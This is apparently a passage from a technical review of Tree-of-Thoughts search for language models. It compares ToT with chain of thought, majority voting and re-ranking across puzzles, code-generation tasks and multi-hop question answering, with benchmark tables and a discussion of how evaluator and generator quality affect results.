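At each step, the program turns the words already in the grid into letter constraints for the remaining clues. For example, if the first two rows are "tasks" and "motor", the first word down must begin with "tm". The model proposes words for the remaining clues, with a confidence level for each, and the program tries the most promising first. The evaluator then checks every unfilled clue. In this example, the clue for the first word down is "to heap", and no English word with that meaning begins with "tm". The evaluator should therefore rate the clue impossible, and the program prunes the state and backtracks. After at most 100 steps,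 the program outputs the state with the most steps completed.

The table shows the percentage of letters, words and whole puzzles that each method got right:

| Method | Letters | Words | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| CoT | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| ToT | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| ToT, with the best state chosen afterwards | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
| ToT without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
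| ToT without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

ToT solved 4 of the 20 puzzles. With so few puzzles, its true success rate could be from about 8% to 42%, but the gain in correct words is too large to be chance. The CoT scores are averages over ten attempts, not the best of ten. Yao and colleagues did not compare ToT with many CoT attempts on the same budget, although they did so for the Game of 24.

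Backtracking mattered most on the crosswords. Without it, the model filled in the most promising clue at each step, for up to 20 steps, and could overwrite earlier words. It got only 20% of the words right, little better than CoT. In the Game of 24, by contrast, a search that kept one state and never went back still solved 45% of the games. This may be because three numbers are often enough for the evaluator to judge whether they can make 24, whereas a wrong crossword word may seem correct until several others fail to fit around it.

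Pruning helped on average but cut off some correct solutions. The puzzles contain rare words, and GPT-4 mistook one, "agend", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the full solution of four puzzles, including three that it had not solved with pruning. It output only one of the four solutions, because the rule for choosing the final state picked the wrong state in the other three puzzles.

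The fourth row of the table shows the same weakness in the standard version, whose search reached the solutions of seven puzzles but output only four. Users would not get the 35% result, because choosing the best state afterwards requires the answer key, but it shows how much a better selection rule could gain.

### Why these tasks suit a tree

Mistakes in the Game of 24 are common, fatal and often easy to spot. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) analysed the games with a method from classical planning that discards any state containing nothing new. The search could discard 88.2% of states on average. The paper also calculated each game's "width", roughly the number of facts a search has to track together to reach a solution. The widths were low, averaging 1.74 and never exceeding 3.

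The search space is also small. The first step has 36 possibilities, the second 18 and the third 6, which makes 3,888 sequences in all. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) counts nearly 13,000 expressions for each set of four numbers. Either number is large for a model that writes one guess at a time, but an ordinary program can try every sequence almost instantly. Since the game can be solved without ToT, it serves as a test of how a language model searches.

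A third advantage is that a partial solution contains everything needed to evaluate it. Whether 4, 4 and 10 can make 24 doesn't depend on how the model reached them, and any error is visible in the numbers. This is only partly true of crosswords, where evaluation also requires knowledge of the words. Both puzzles still require the generator to propose good steps, and Yao and colleagues found that using a weaker model as the generator hurt performance more than using it as the evaluator.

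Few everyday questions have all of these features. On two common question sets where GPT-4 with CoT already did well, ToT improved results only slightly. Yao and colleagues recommend ToT for tasks that CoT can't handle, because ToT can require generating 5 to 100 times as many tokens.

### Game of 24 scores without a tree

Newer models solve most Game of 24 puzzles in a single chain of thought. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models, and *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning turned on. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports chain-of-thought scores for four commercial and open models from 2024 and early 2025.

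| Model | Games solved with one chain |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 95.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% |

These tests weren't limited to the hard games that GPT-4 faced in 2023, so not every score can be compared directly with 74%. The top model solved 95.0% of all 1,362 games, which means it failed 68. Even if all 68 were among the 462 games ranked 901 or harder, it would still have solved 85% of those. The games have been online for years, so some models may have seen solutions during training.

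The small Qwen3 models also did better than their scores suggest. Of the 1.7B model's answers, 12.1% broke the required format or used the wrong numbers, and 6.4% reached the 8,192-token limit. Fewer than 1% gave a valid expression with the wrong value or falsely claimed that no solution existed.

Results from 2025 were more mixed. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave three reasoning models 25 games in one prompt and then 25 harder ones, and did not allow them to use code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of the first set and 65% of the second, while OpenAI's o3 fell from 85% to 22% and DeepSeek-R1 from 62% to 32%. The most common mistake was declaring a game unsolvable, and a model that did this once was more likely to do it again. Putting 25 games in one prompt may therefore have lowered the scores considerably.

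### Search inside the chain

Li and colleagues reconstructed the search tree implied by each Qwen3 chain and found a "shallow fan" in the Game of 24. The model tries one combination of the four numbers, returns to the start and tries another.

Because no program kept track of this search, the models often rechecked confirmed results or continued from combinations they had already rejected. In some chains, they found a correct solution but kept searching and ended with a wrong answer. ToT's program prevents much of this by storing the states and selecting which to extend.

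An outside program can also help without building a tree. Bhat and colleagues had code check the equations in the chain while the model was still writing, and interrupt when one broke the rules. Qwen3-30B's score rose from 95.0% to 97.2%, and it used 38% fewer tokens. In another experiment, they stopped the model once it had stated the same solution a set number of times in a row, which cut its token use by 32% with no loss of accuracy. Across their tasks, ToT with the same model used 7 to 18 times as many tokens as a single chain.

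More search within the chain does seem to help in games. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that models whose chains contained larger search trees won more games in a tournament. The open model GPT-OSS-120B also searched more and won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The paper treats this as causal evidence that search improves play. But the higher setting also gives the model more tokens for other work, such as checking its moves, so the result doesn't show whether search caused the extra wins.

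### Crossword scores without a tree

In *LR^2Bench* (2025), the early reasoning model o1-mini got about 59% of the words right in 5×5 crosswords but completed only 4% of the grids. GPT-4 with ToT had scored about the same on words and much higher on whole puzzles, though the puzzles were different. In *CrossWordBench* (2025), o3-mini at its high setting got 58.7% of the words right on 7×7 grids and 44.5% on 14×14 grids.

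Current models do much better on far larger puzzles. *CulturalCrosswords* (Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues, 2026) has 53 crosswords built from riddles in 42 languages, averaging 95 answers per crossword. The models could not run code or search the web. GPT-6 Astra placed 88.3% of the answers correctly in a completed grid. Gemini 4 Argon got 91.1% right when it saw the grid but only had to list the answers.

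These puzzles test search less than the 5×5 ones do, because a word may share only one letter with the rest of the grid. The models still made some use of the crossings. When they were shown the grid as well as the answer lengths, the share of crossings with matching letters rose from 61.8% to 71.5%, averaged over 11 model configurations. The share of correct answers rose by only 2.8 points, so many of the words that now fitted together were still wrong.

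Filling in the grid was a separate difficulty for some models. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 75.6% of the answers right as a list but only 5.4% in a grid, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 82.6% as a list and 80.4% in a grid. In the 2023 experiment, the ToT program kept track of the grid for GPT-4 and worked out the letter constraints at every step, whereas the CoT prompt left both tasks to the model. Some of ToT's advantage on crosswords may therefore have come from the program's handling of the grid rather than from the search.

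## Tree-of-Thoughts re-tested: model size, evaluation and equal budgets

The main 2023 experiments used GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator, so they couldn't show which role mattered more or whether weaker models would benefit. Later studies varied the two roles separately, and a few gave CoT a budget closer to ToT's.

### Swapping the two roles

In a smaller experiment, Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one or both roles. The table shows the share of Game of 24 puzzles solved:

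| | GPT-3.5 evaluates | GPT-4 evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 generates | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 generates | 64% | 74% |

Upgrading the generator added 43 to 45 points, while upgrading the evaluator added only 10 to 12. Wang, Jain and colleagues repeated the swap and got similar results, with 68% for GPT-4 as the generator and GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, and 30% with the roles reversed.

The evaluator was nevertheless the expensive part. In the repeat experiment, 100 games cost $159.87 with GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator, and $33.53 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. Rating each state once instead of three times lowered the share of games solved only from 74% to 73%. But ToT does need some evaluation, because when the program chose at random which states to keep, its top answer was wrong in every game.

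### Small and large open models

Qiqi Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, tested whether the same pattern holds for open models of different sizes. They used the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which. The 8B and 70B models below are versions of Llama 3, and the 2B model is Google's Gemma. The numbers are success rates in percent:

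| Task and generator | Direct answer | CoT | ToT, 2B evaluator | ToT, 8B evaluator | ToT, 70B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, 8B | 2.28 | 1.57 | 0.18 | 1.29 | 1.85 |
| Game of 24, 70B | 3.47 | 10.44 | 10.76 | 33.38 | 33.76 |
| Knights and Knaves, 8B | 17.63 | 17.70 | – | 20.50 | 21.33 |
| Knights and Knaves, 70B | 39.87 | 40.37 | – | 52.00 | 52.00 |

In the Game of 24, ToT with the 8B generator did worse than direct answering, no matter which model was the evaluator. With the 70B generator and a good enough evaluator, ToT did about three times as well as CoT.

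These scores look low next to GPT-4's 74% partly because they are calculated differently. ToT ends with up to five answers per game, and the study's success rate is the average share of them that are correct. By that measure, GPT-4 with ToT scored 40% in the experiment by Wang, Jain and colleagues, even though its top answer was right in 74% of games. The 70B model is therefore closer to GPT-4 than it seems. However, the program helped the 70B model by removing obviously invalid steps before they reached the evaluator.

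To find out why the small generator failed, Qiqi Chen and colleagues paired each generator with a simulated evaluator that never made a mistake and counted how many proposed steps could still lead to a solution. In the first two steps of the Game of 24, fewer than a quarter could. By the third step, when only two numbers remain, even the 8B model's share was above 78%. The smaller models then had trouble merging the three equations into the final expression and often copied one from the examples in the prompt. Some of their failures were therefore formatting failures after a successful search.

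The evaluator's size mattered much less. Replacing the 8B evaluator with the 70B one hardly changed any of the results, including those in the Game of 24 when a simulated generator of fixed quality proposed the steps. Qiqi Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are better generators but not much better evaluators, and recommend pairing a large generator with a small evaluator.

That advice holds only if the small evaluator can do the arithmetic. With Gemma 2B as the evaluator (the 2B column), the 70B generator's score fell by two-thirds, to the level of CoT.

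### How ToT can fall below CoT on Knights and Knaves

ToT beat CoT on Knights and Knaves in every pairing of a real generator model with a real evaluator model, although the 8B generator's lead of about 3 points could be chance. ToT fell below CoT only when Qiqi Chen and colleagues replaced the evaluator with random choice or a simulated evaluator of low accuracy.

The structure of the search explains this. The puzzles had three characters, and the program settled their identities one at a time. At each step the generator made two proposals, the evaluator picked one, and the program never went back. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a single wrong choice ruins the attempt. If every choice is right with probability p, the whole puzzle comes out right with probability p³:

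| Chance that each choice is right | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 74% | 41% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |

The 70B model solved 40% of the puzzles with CoT, so each choice in the tree has to be right about 74% of the time to match that. This rough calculation assumes that the choices are independent and that the generator always offers the right identity.

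The choices are also hard to judge one by one. Suppose A says B is a liar, B says C is a liar, and C says A and B are both liars. A's statement alone doesn't show whether A is honest. If A is honest, then B lies and C tells the truth, but this contradicts C's claim that A is a liar. So A is a liar, B is honest and C is a liar. An evaluator has to work through the whole puzzle to judge the first step. A single chain of thought can assume A is honest, run into the contradiction and start again, which this version of ToT can't do.

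Mistakes in the search matter less in the Game of 24, because a game often has several solutions and the search keeps five states instead of one. CoT is also easier to beat there because it solves so few games.

### The 90% threshold

Another 2024 study, *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* by Ziru Chen, White and colleagues, emphasizes the evaluator far more. It compared tree search with re-ranking, a simpler method in which the generator writes several complete solutions and the evaluator picks the best. The generator, always CodeLlama-13B, wrote SQL database queries for questions from the Spider and Bird collections and short Python programs for GSM8K word problems.

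Their tree search added one query clause or one line of code at a time. To score a partial program, it had the generator complete the program in several ways and used the evaluator's highest score for those completions. In preliminary tests, language models had struggled to judge unfinished programs directly.

Ziru Chen and colleagues first simulated evaluators of varying accuracy. Each returned a program's true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking up to τ = 0.8, then improved sharply and overtook it at τ = 0.9. The claim that tree search needs an evaluator that is at least 90% accurate comes from this result.

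They then measured how often real models gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one:

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

When GPT-3.5 could see each program's output, tree search solved 66.0% of the Spider questions and re-ranking solved 67.0%. On Bird, tree search solved 22.7% and re-ranking 22.3%, but tree search took 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 for re-ranking.

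Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search had no statistically significant advantage over re-ranking on Bird or GSM8K, though it scored 76.2% on Spider, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. GPT-4 Turbo was above the threshold on GSM8K, but Ziru Chen and colleagues left it out of the full searches because of its cost, so they didn't test tree search on word problems with the real evaluator most likely to make it worthwhile.

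### Whether the two findings conflict

One study concludes that the generator matters most, and the other that the evaluator determines whether tree search is useful. The results are compatible, mainly because the studies compared ToT with different baselines.

Qiqi Chen and colleagues compared Tree-of-Thoughts with CoT, which uses no evaluator. Re-ranking uses an evaluator to choose among finished answers, so it gets much of the benefit of good evaluation without a tree. A tree search can therefore easily beat a single chain and still be no better than picking the best of five finished answers.

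The gain from a better evaluator also depends on the generator. If the generator offers a useful step with probability g and the evaluator keeps it with probability e, a search without backtracking completes three steps with probability (g × e)³. Improving e from 0.8 to 1 raises the success rate from 6% to 12.5% with a weak generator (g = 0.5), and from 44% to 86% with a strong one (g = 0.95). Qiqi Chen and colleagues found this pattern in the Game of 24, where more accurate simulated evaluators helped the 70B generator more than the 8B one.

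Whether a small model is a good enough evaluator depends on the task. Judging a position in the Game of 24 takes only a little arithmetic, but judging an SQL query requires understanding both the question and the database. The larger commercial models were clearly better than CodeLlama at evaluating SQL queries.

An evaluator's accuracy can also be misleading. Wang, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its own answers were correct. On GSM8K its verdicts were right 93.7% of the time, but most of the answers were correct, and GPT-4 approved nearly all of them, including 84% of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA it approved 97% of the wrong answers. A search that used such an evaluator would have little basis for abandoning a bad branch.

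The 90% figure therefore applies to one generator, two kinds of programming task and one way of simulating errors. It doesn't apply to the Game of 24, where ToT beat even a perfect re-ranker. In the repeat experiment, picking the best of 100 CoT attempts would have solved 56% of the games, compared with ToT's 74%.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

ToT's clearest win at an equal budget is also on the Game of 24. Wang, Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 with self-consistency soon stopped improving as chains were added, and solved only 17% of the games with 100 chains. No realistic number of extra chains would have closed the gap to ToT.

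They also report that ToT with GPT-3.5 did considerably worse than self-consistency, and advise using simpler methods with weak models. Their detailed results only partly support this. ToT's top answer was right in 25% of the games and the most common CoT answer in 4%, so a user without a way to check answers would have done better with ToT. CoT was ahead, by 46% to 35%, only when a game counted as solved if any of the answers was correct, and it had 100 answers to ToT's five.

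On ordinary mathematics and science questions, CoT with majority voting does better. In *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight prompting methods on six models and six benchmarks, including GSM8K and high-school physics, measuring cost by the price of input and output tokens. Some of the more elaborate methods won at small budgets, but as the budget grew, voting overtook them in about 80% of the combinations of model and benchmark.

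A method can have the best single answers and still lose a vote. On one GSM8K question, a prompt that first asks for the relevant principles gave the right answer 64% of the time, but 35% of its answers were the same wrong number. CoT was right 60% of the time, and its errors were split evenly between two wrong numbers. The chance that a vote gives the right answer is then:

| Answers sampled | Principles first | CoT |
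|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 76.9% |

The right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one, so it helps if the errors are spread over many different answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that elaborate prompts lead a model to give the same few answers.

This study is weaker evidence about ToT than about the other methods. Its version of ToT generates several complete solutions and has the model choose one, so it never evaluates a partial solution. Liu and colleagues also didn't run it with very large numbers of samples. They did test least-to-most prompting properly, and estimate that with unlimited votes it would score 0.1 to 1 point below CoT, depending on the model.

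Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, ran a real step-by-step tree on 11 tasks. The budgets were not equal, but since ToT had the largest, its losses are informative. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-4o on six of the tasks, along with the reasoning model o1, which got a plain prompt:

| Task | GPT-4o, CoT | GPT-4o, ToT | o1 |
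|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 14.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Packing items into the fewest bins | 75.0 | 77.0 | 99.0 |
| HotpotQA | 52.9 | 38.2 | 59.0 |
| Yes/no questions with unstated steps (StrategyQA) | 79.2 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Logical deduction (ProntoQA) | 91.8 | 32.8 | 74.0 |
| Finding a meeting time | 47.0 | 41.4 | 90.0 |

ToT did much better than CoT on the Game of 24 and worse on four of the other five tasks. On bin packing it scored slightly higher than a single chain, but a vote among five chains scored 86%. The logical deduction result partly reflects the grading, which required the whole chain of deductions to be correct, not just the answer.

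ToT used far more extra tokens with small models. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B with ToT generated about 18 times as many tokens as a vote among five chains and scored 60.0%, compared with 86.7% for the vote. Parashar and colleagues attribute such losses to the model choosing wrong intermediate steps. With the 405B model, ToT also lost its advantage on two planning tasks once solutions needed more than about four steps, and then fell below CoT. Repeated misjudgments would have this effect, because the model could drop the right branch at each extra level of the tree.

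A specially trained evaluator doesn't necessarily solve this. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) examines process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. It reports that tree search guided by such a model was no more accurate than re-ranking complete solutions, despite using more computation. The scores became less reliable deeper into a solution. The tree search with the best average rank ignored the scores of intermediate steps and used only those of finished solutions.

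### Outer search on reasoning models

Reasoning models already try alternatives and backtrack within one chain, so an outer tree has less to add. In the comparison by Parashar and colleagues, o1 beat GPT-4o with ToT on all six tasks in the table, and the smaller o1-mini scored 77% on the Game of 24, higher than o1. Because o1 and GPT-4o are different models, the comparison doesn't show how adding a tree would affect o1.

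Search within a chain differs from ToT's search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes example chains in which a model, after a failed attempt, switches to a different approach instead of branching from an intermediate step. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) converts long chains into trees and finds that DeepSeek-R1 tends to give up on details early and return to its first steps, while Grok-3-mini-beta changes direction less often. Unlike these chains, an outer program could in principle keep a good partial solution and branch from it.

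Sampling several chains and voting helps reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that majority voting raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 79.8% to 86.7%. Voting didn't let models without reasoning training catch up, even when they used as many tokens in total. DeepSeek-R1's long chains still sometimes got stuck on a wrong line of thought, and the paper suggests that either voting or Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of earlier attempts to decide where to explore next, could help.

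There is little direct evidence for tree search. *SEER* (2025) compares a tree search for writing code with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The tree search averaged 75.6% and the reasoning model 73.0%. The comparison does not show whether adding search to a reasoning model helps. *SEER* also describes it as not entirely fair, because the reasoning model learned from a stronger model's output.

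More recent work tries to make the search less wasteful. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) argues that a fixed number of branches per step holds tree search back compared with repeated sampling. Its method relies on outside feedback to decide at each point whether to write a new answer or improve an existing one. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) changes how Monte Carlo tree search tracks what it has explored. On 60 competition problems, this reduced generated tokens by 22% for Qwen3-4B and 42% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. These reductions are relative to ordinary tree search, so they don't show whether either search is worth the computation it uses.

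The missing experiment would compare the accuracy of an outer tree with that of a vote among independent chains, using the same reasoning model and the same number of tokens for each. Bhat and colleagues found that ToT used 7 to 18 times as many tokens as a single chain from the same reasoning model, which suggests that the vote should get roughly 7 to 18 chains. Voting alone gained DeepSeek-R1 about 7 points, so beating a single chain would not be enough to show that the tree's search helps.

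## Tree search on multi-hop questions

The wording of most multi-hop questions shows what to look up first, so a tree search has few options to choose from. On these questions, ToT has at best beaten CoT by a few points, and in some tests it did much worse.

### Two trials of 100 questions

Besides their three main tasks, Yao and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 100 questions each from GSM8K and StrategyQA. StrategyQA contains yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires comparing when Aristotle lived with when laptops appeared.

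The tree was the one from the creative writing task, with strategies and solutions in place of plans and passages. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 51 | 73 |
| CoT | 86 | 82 |
| ToT | 90 | 83 |

CoT improved on direct answering by 35 points on GSM8K and 9 on StrategyQA, and ToT added only 4 and 1 more. Yao and colleagues attribute the small gains to GPT-4's already high scores with CoT and, on StrategyQA, to models being limited by missing knowledge rather than reasoning. Generating five strategies for answering a question doesn't help if the model doesn't know a date it needs.

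A hundred questions are too few to establish differences this small. With 83 correct answers, ToT's true accuracy on StrategyQA could be from about 74% to 89%. On GSM8K, even if ToT corrected four of CoT's errors and introduced none, two equally good methods would produce a split that one-sided in one trial out of eight. Neither these tests nor the creative writing task compared ToT with a vote among ordinary chains of thought.

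Parashar and colleagues found that ToT lowered GPT-4o's scores on both StrategyQA and HotpotQA, but that tree search helped Llama models on StrategyQA. The search generated supporting facts for each question, and the researchers think the models could use these facts well because they only had to answer yes or no. It didn't help the Llama models on HotpotQA, perhaps partly because the prompts already contained the supporting facts, leaving less for the model to add.

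### When a chain is enough

In *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ask whether breaking a problem into steps helps and, separately, whether finding the right steps requires a search.

For the first question, they estimate how much a model would have to learn if it stored its rules as tables. Suppose a multi-hop question and its documents contain V entities and E relations, each with K possible values. To answer directly, the model needs an entry for every combination, or K^(V+E) entries. To answer step by step, it mainly has to recognise when an entity in the question matches one in a document, which takes K² entries, and when a relation matches, which takes another K². With K = 10 and V + E = 6, direct answering needs a million entries and matching needs about 200. Networks don't store such tables, so this is a rough guide, but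 it suggests why breaking a question into steps helps. The argument applies equally to CoT and ToT.

Whether a search is needed depends on how hard it is to choose the next step. For example, MuSiQue includes the question of who the hitman from *The Hitman's Bodyguard* played in *Star Wars*. The model has to identify the actor first, Samuel L. Jackson, and then find his role. In general, the model can pick any fact in the question with just one unknown and fill it in. Each sub-question in MuSiQue has a single correct answer, so there are no alternative answers to explore.

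The experiments fit this analysis. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 20 paragraphs per question and six solved examples. With GPT-4, ToT did about as well as CoT. With GPT-3.5 it did worse, because the model tended to jump to a final answer instead of writing the next sub-question. Ordinary CoT also went wrong when the program stopped GPT-3.5 after every line and prompted it to continue. So some of ToT's loss came from interrupting the model, which any program that builds a tree step by step has to do. Self-consistency scored slightly higher than ToT.

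In 16 of 20 failures that the researchers examined, the model generated the right sub-question but took the wrong answer from the paragraphs; the other four came from a bad sub-question. Replacing the sentences in the paragraphs with short statements of the form "entity, relation, entity" raised the scores substantially, and voting then no longer helped, which suggests that voting had mostly been correcting reading errors. Proposing more sub-questions doesn't address such errors unless the evaluator detects that an answer is wrong.

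The same reasoning applies to GSM8K. Kang and colleagues checked 50 problems and found that 49 can be solved by repeatedly choosing an equation with one unknown. ToT did about as well as CoT, and self-consistency did better than ToT with the same token budget.

### When the next hop is ambiguous

Search can help with flight planning because the request doesn't identify the intermediate stops. One route from Singapore to New Orleans, for example, goes through San Francisco and Houston. With N cities, a model that picks the next stop directly must have learned the right choice for each of about N² pairs of current city and destination. With ToT, the model only has to list the direct flights from a city, and an ordinary search program finds the route. The information needed then grows roughly as N log N. For GPT-3.5, ToT was slightly better than CoT on routes between large cities and much better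 on routes between mid-sized ones, as expected when there are more cities to choose from.

A factual question can also require choosing among several candidates. To find which member of the Beatles was born in 1943, the first hop gives four names and the second has to eliminate three. Kang and colleagues suggest that ToT might be more effective on datasets where this is common. But a chain could also list the four names and check each birth year. When the researchers had the model write out the whole flight search as one chain, GPT-3.5 did about as well as with ToT, but GPT-4 did worse than with ToT. A separate search program therefore seems most useful when there are too many candidates to list.

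### Sub-questions as branches

Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues (2024), in *STOC-TOT*, report the best results for a tree on multi-hop questions. Their method, also called STOC-TOT, works with a set of paragraphs, some relevant and some not:

1. The model proposes one or more sub-questions, and each becomes a branch.
2. It checks whether a sub-question merely repeats the question before it. If so, it stops extending that branch.
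3. It selects evidence and answers each remaining sub-question.
4. It estimates the probability that each branch is on the right track. The prompt asks whether the sub-question is clear, whether it fits the earlier steps and whether the evidence supports the answer.
5. It continues from the new sub-questions and answers, for at most five rounds. The program multiplies the probabilities along each path and returns the answer with the highest product.

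A path's score is the product of its step ratings, so a path with steps rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.65. Multiplying favours short paths, which could be a problem when some branches need more steps than others. Two steps rated 0.8 give 0.64, while three steps rated 0.85 give only 0.61. The ratings are the model's own probability estimates, so the method depends on the model being a good evaluator.

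The other addition is constrained decoding, which limits the words the model can use in an answer. The program lists the words in the question and the evidence, except very common ones. With open models, it sets the score of every word not on the list to minus infinity, so the model can't produce it. Bi and colleagues couldn't change the scores inside the GPT models, so they put the list in the prompt and told the model to use only those words. Either version can prevent the model from inventing a name, but the model can still choose the wrong name from the text.

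They tested the method on 200 questions from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly:

| Dataset and model | Direct | CoT | ToT | STOC-TOT, any words | STOC-TOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 34.0 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 2 70B | 30.5 | 33.5 | 35.5 | 40.5 | 43.0 |
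| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 27.5 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-3.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| MuSiQue, Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

Plain ToT beat CoT by at most 3 points, or six questions, and did slightly worse than CoT with Llama 3 8B. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that ToT and CoT perform about equally on MuSiQue with GPT-4.

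STOC-TOT beat CoT by 8.5 to 10 points with the GPT models and by 9.5 with Llama 2 70B. It gained at most 2 points with the small Llama models, including Llama 2 13B, which isn't in the table. Constrained decoding accounts for a quarter to a half of the larger gains. Since CoT and plain ToT didn't use it, the fairer comparison uses the "any words" column, where STOC-TOT's lead over CoT is 5 to 7.5 points.

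Even that advantage may not come from branching. STOC-TOT also selects evidence separately for each sub-question, which should help if most errors are reading errors. It makes many more model calls than CoT, and Bi and colleagues didn't test self-consistency with a similar number of calls as a baseline. They list the running time as a limitation and left Llama 2 70B out of the MuSiQue test because of it. A useful control would run several unbranched chains, each with the same sub-questions, evidence selection and word list, and take a vote among their answers.

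### Question types and numbers of hops

HotpotQA has two main kinds of question, as *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) explains. In a bridge question, an entity in one article identifies the second article needed for the answer. In a comparison question, the model has to compare properties of two entities, such as the nationalities of Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood.

Bi and colleagues found that STOC-TOT with GPT-4 answered 57–59% of the bridge questions correctly and 74–77% of the comparison questions. Scores varied with the type of question used as the example in the prompt, and models usually did slightly better when the example was the same type as the question they had to answer. But there were only 34 comparison questions, so the difference between 74% and 77% is one question.

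They also sorted 100 of the questions by whether the sub-questions had to come in a fixed order. STOC-TOT beat CoT and ToT on both the 59 questions with a fixed order and the 41 without one, and its lead was larger on the 41. On MuSiQue, it did best at every number of hops. That comparison used only GPT-4, because the other models did badly on three- and four-hop questions with every method.

The larger lead on questions without a fixed order is surprising if the purpose of a tree is to avoid dead ends. One example question in the STOC-TOT prompt is whether Tokyo and Busan are in the same country. The tree has a branch starting with each city, but neither start is a mistake, since the model needs both facts and can look them up in either order. The second branch may help mainly by giving the model another attempt at the same lookups, which a vote among independent chains would also provide.

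### Alternatives and parts

The Tokyo and Busan example blurs the distinction between two kinds of tree. In a tree of alternatives, each branch is a different way to solve the whole problem, and only one has to succeed. ToT searches this kind of tree on the Game of 24, where any one valid solution is enough. The branches of a tree of parts are pieces of a single solution, and in the simplest case all of them have to be right. For example, comparing Derrickson's nationality with Ed Wood's requires knowing both.

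Adding branches has opposite effects in the two cases. If each branch is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chances are:

| Branches | At least one is right | All are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 3 | 99% | 51% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 41% |

The middle column is an upper limit for a tree of alternatives, because the evaluator still has to pick the right branch. A tree of parts has to combine its branches instead of choosing between them, and any wrong part can make the final answer wrong. Splitting a problem is worthwhile only if the parts are enough easier than the whole to make up for this.

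### Splitting a task into smaller copies

Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Tree of Problems*, tested a method that splits a task into a tree of smaller versions of itself, without search or scoring. To join the last letters of 16 names, for example, the program splits the list in half. The model solves each half with CoT, then joins the two results in response to a further prompt.

In their tests on this task with a version of GPT-3.5, CoT succeeded on 66.2% of lists with eight names and 25.2% of lists with 16. If a list of 16 is correct only when both halves are, one would expect a score of 0.662 × 0.662 = 44%, and the tree scored 44.4%. Merging two strings is easy, so nearly all of the failures must have come from the halves. Splitting the list further, down to pairs of names, raised the score to 85.8%. This took 15 model calls, the same number as least-to-most prompting, which scored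 74.2%. A vote among 16 chains scored only 11.6%.

The method also beat ToT on the three tasks that Zebaze and colleagues compared directly. It correctly sorted 68% of lists of 32 numbers, compared with 17% for ToT and 2% for CoT. It scored 65% on finding the common elements of two sets, compared with 25% for ToT, and 31% on counting the countries mentioned in a text, compared with zero for ToT. These tasks can be split in an obvious way, so there is little to gain from searching among alternatives.

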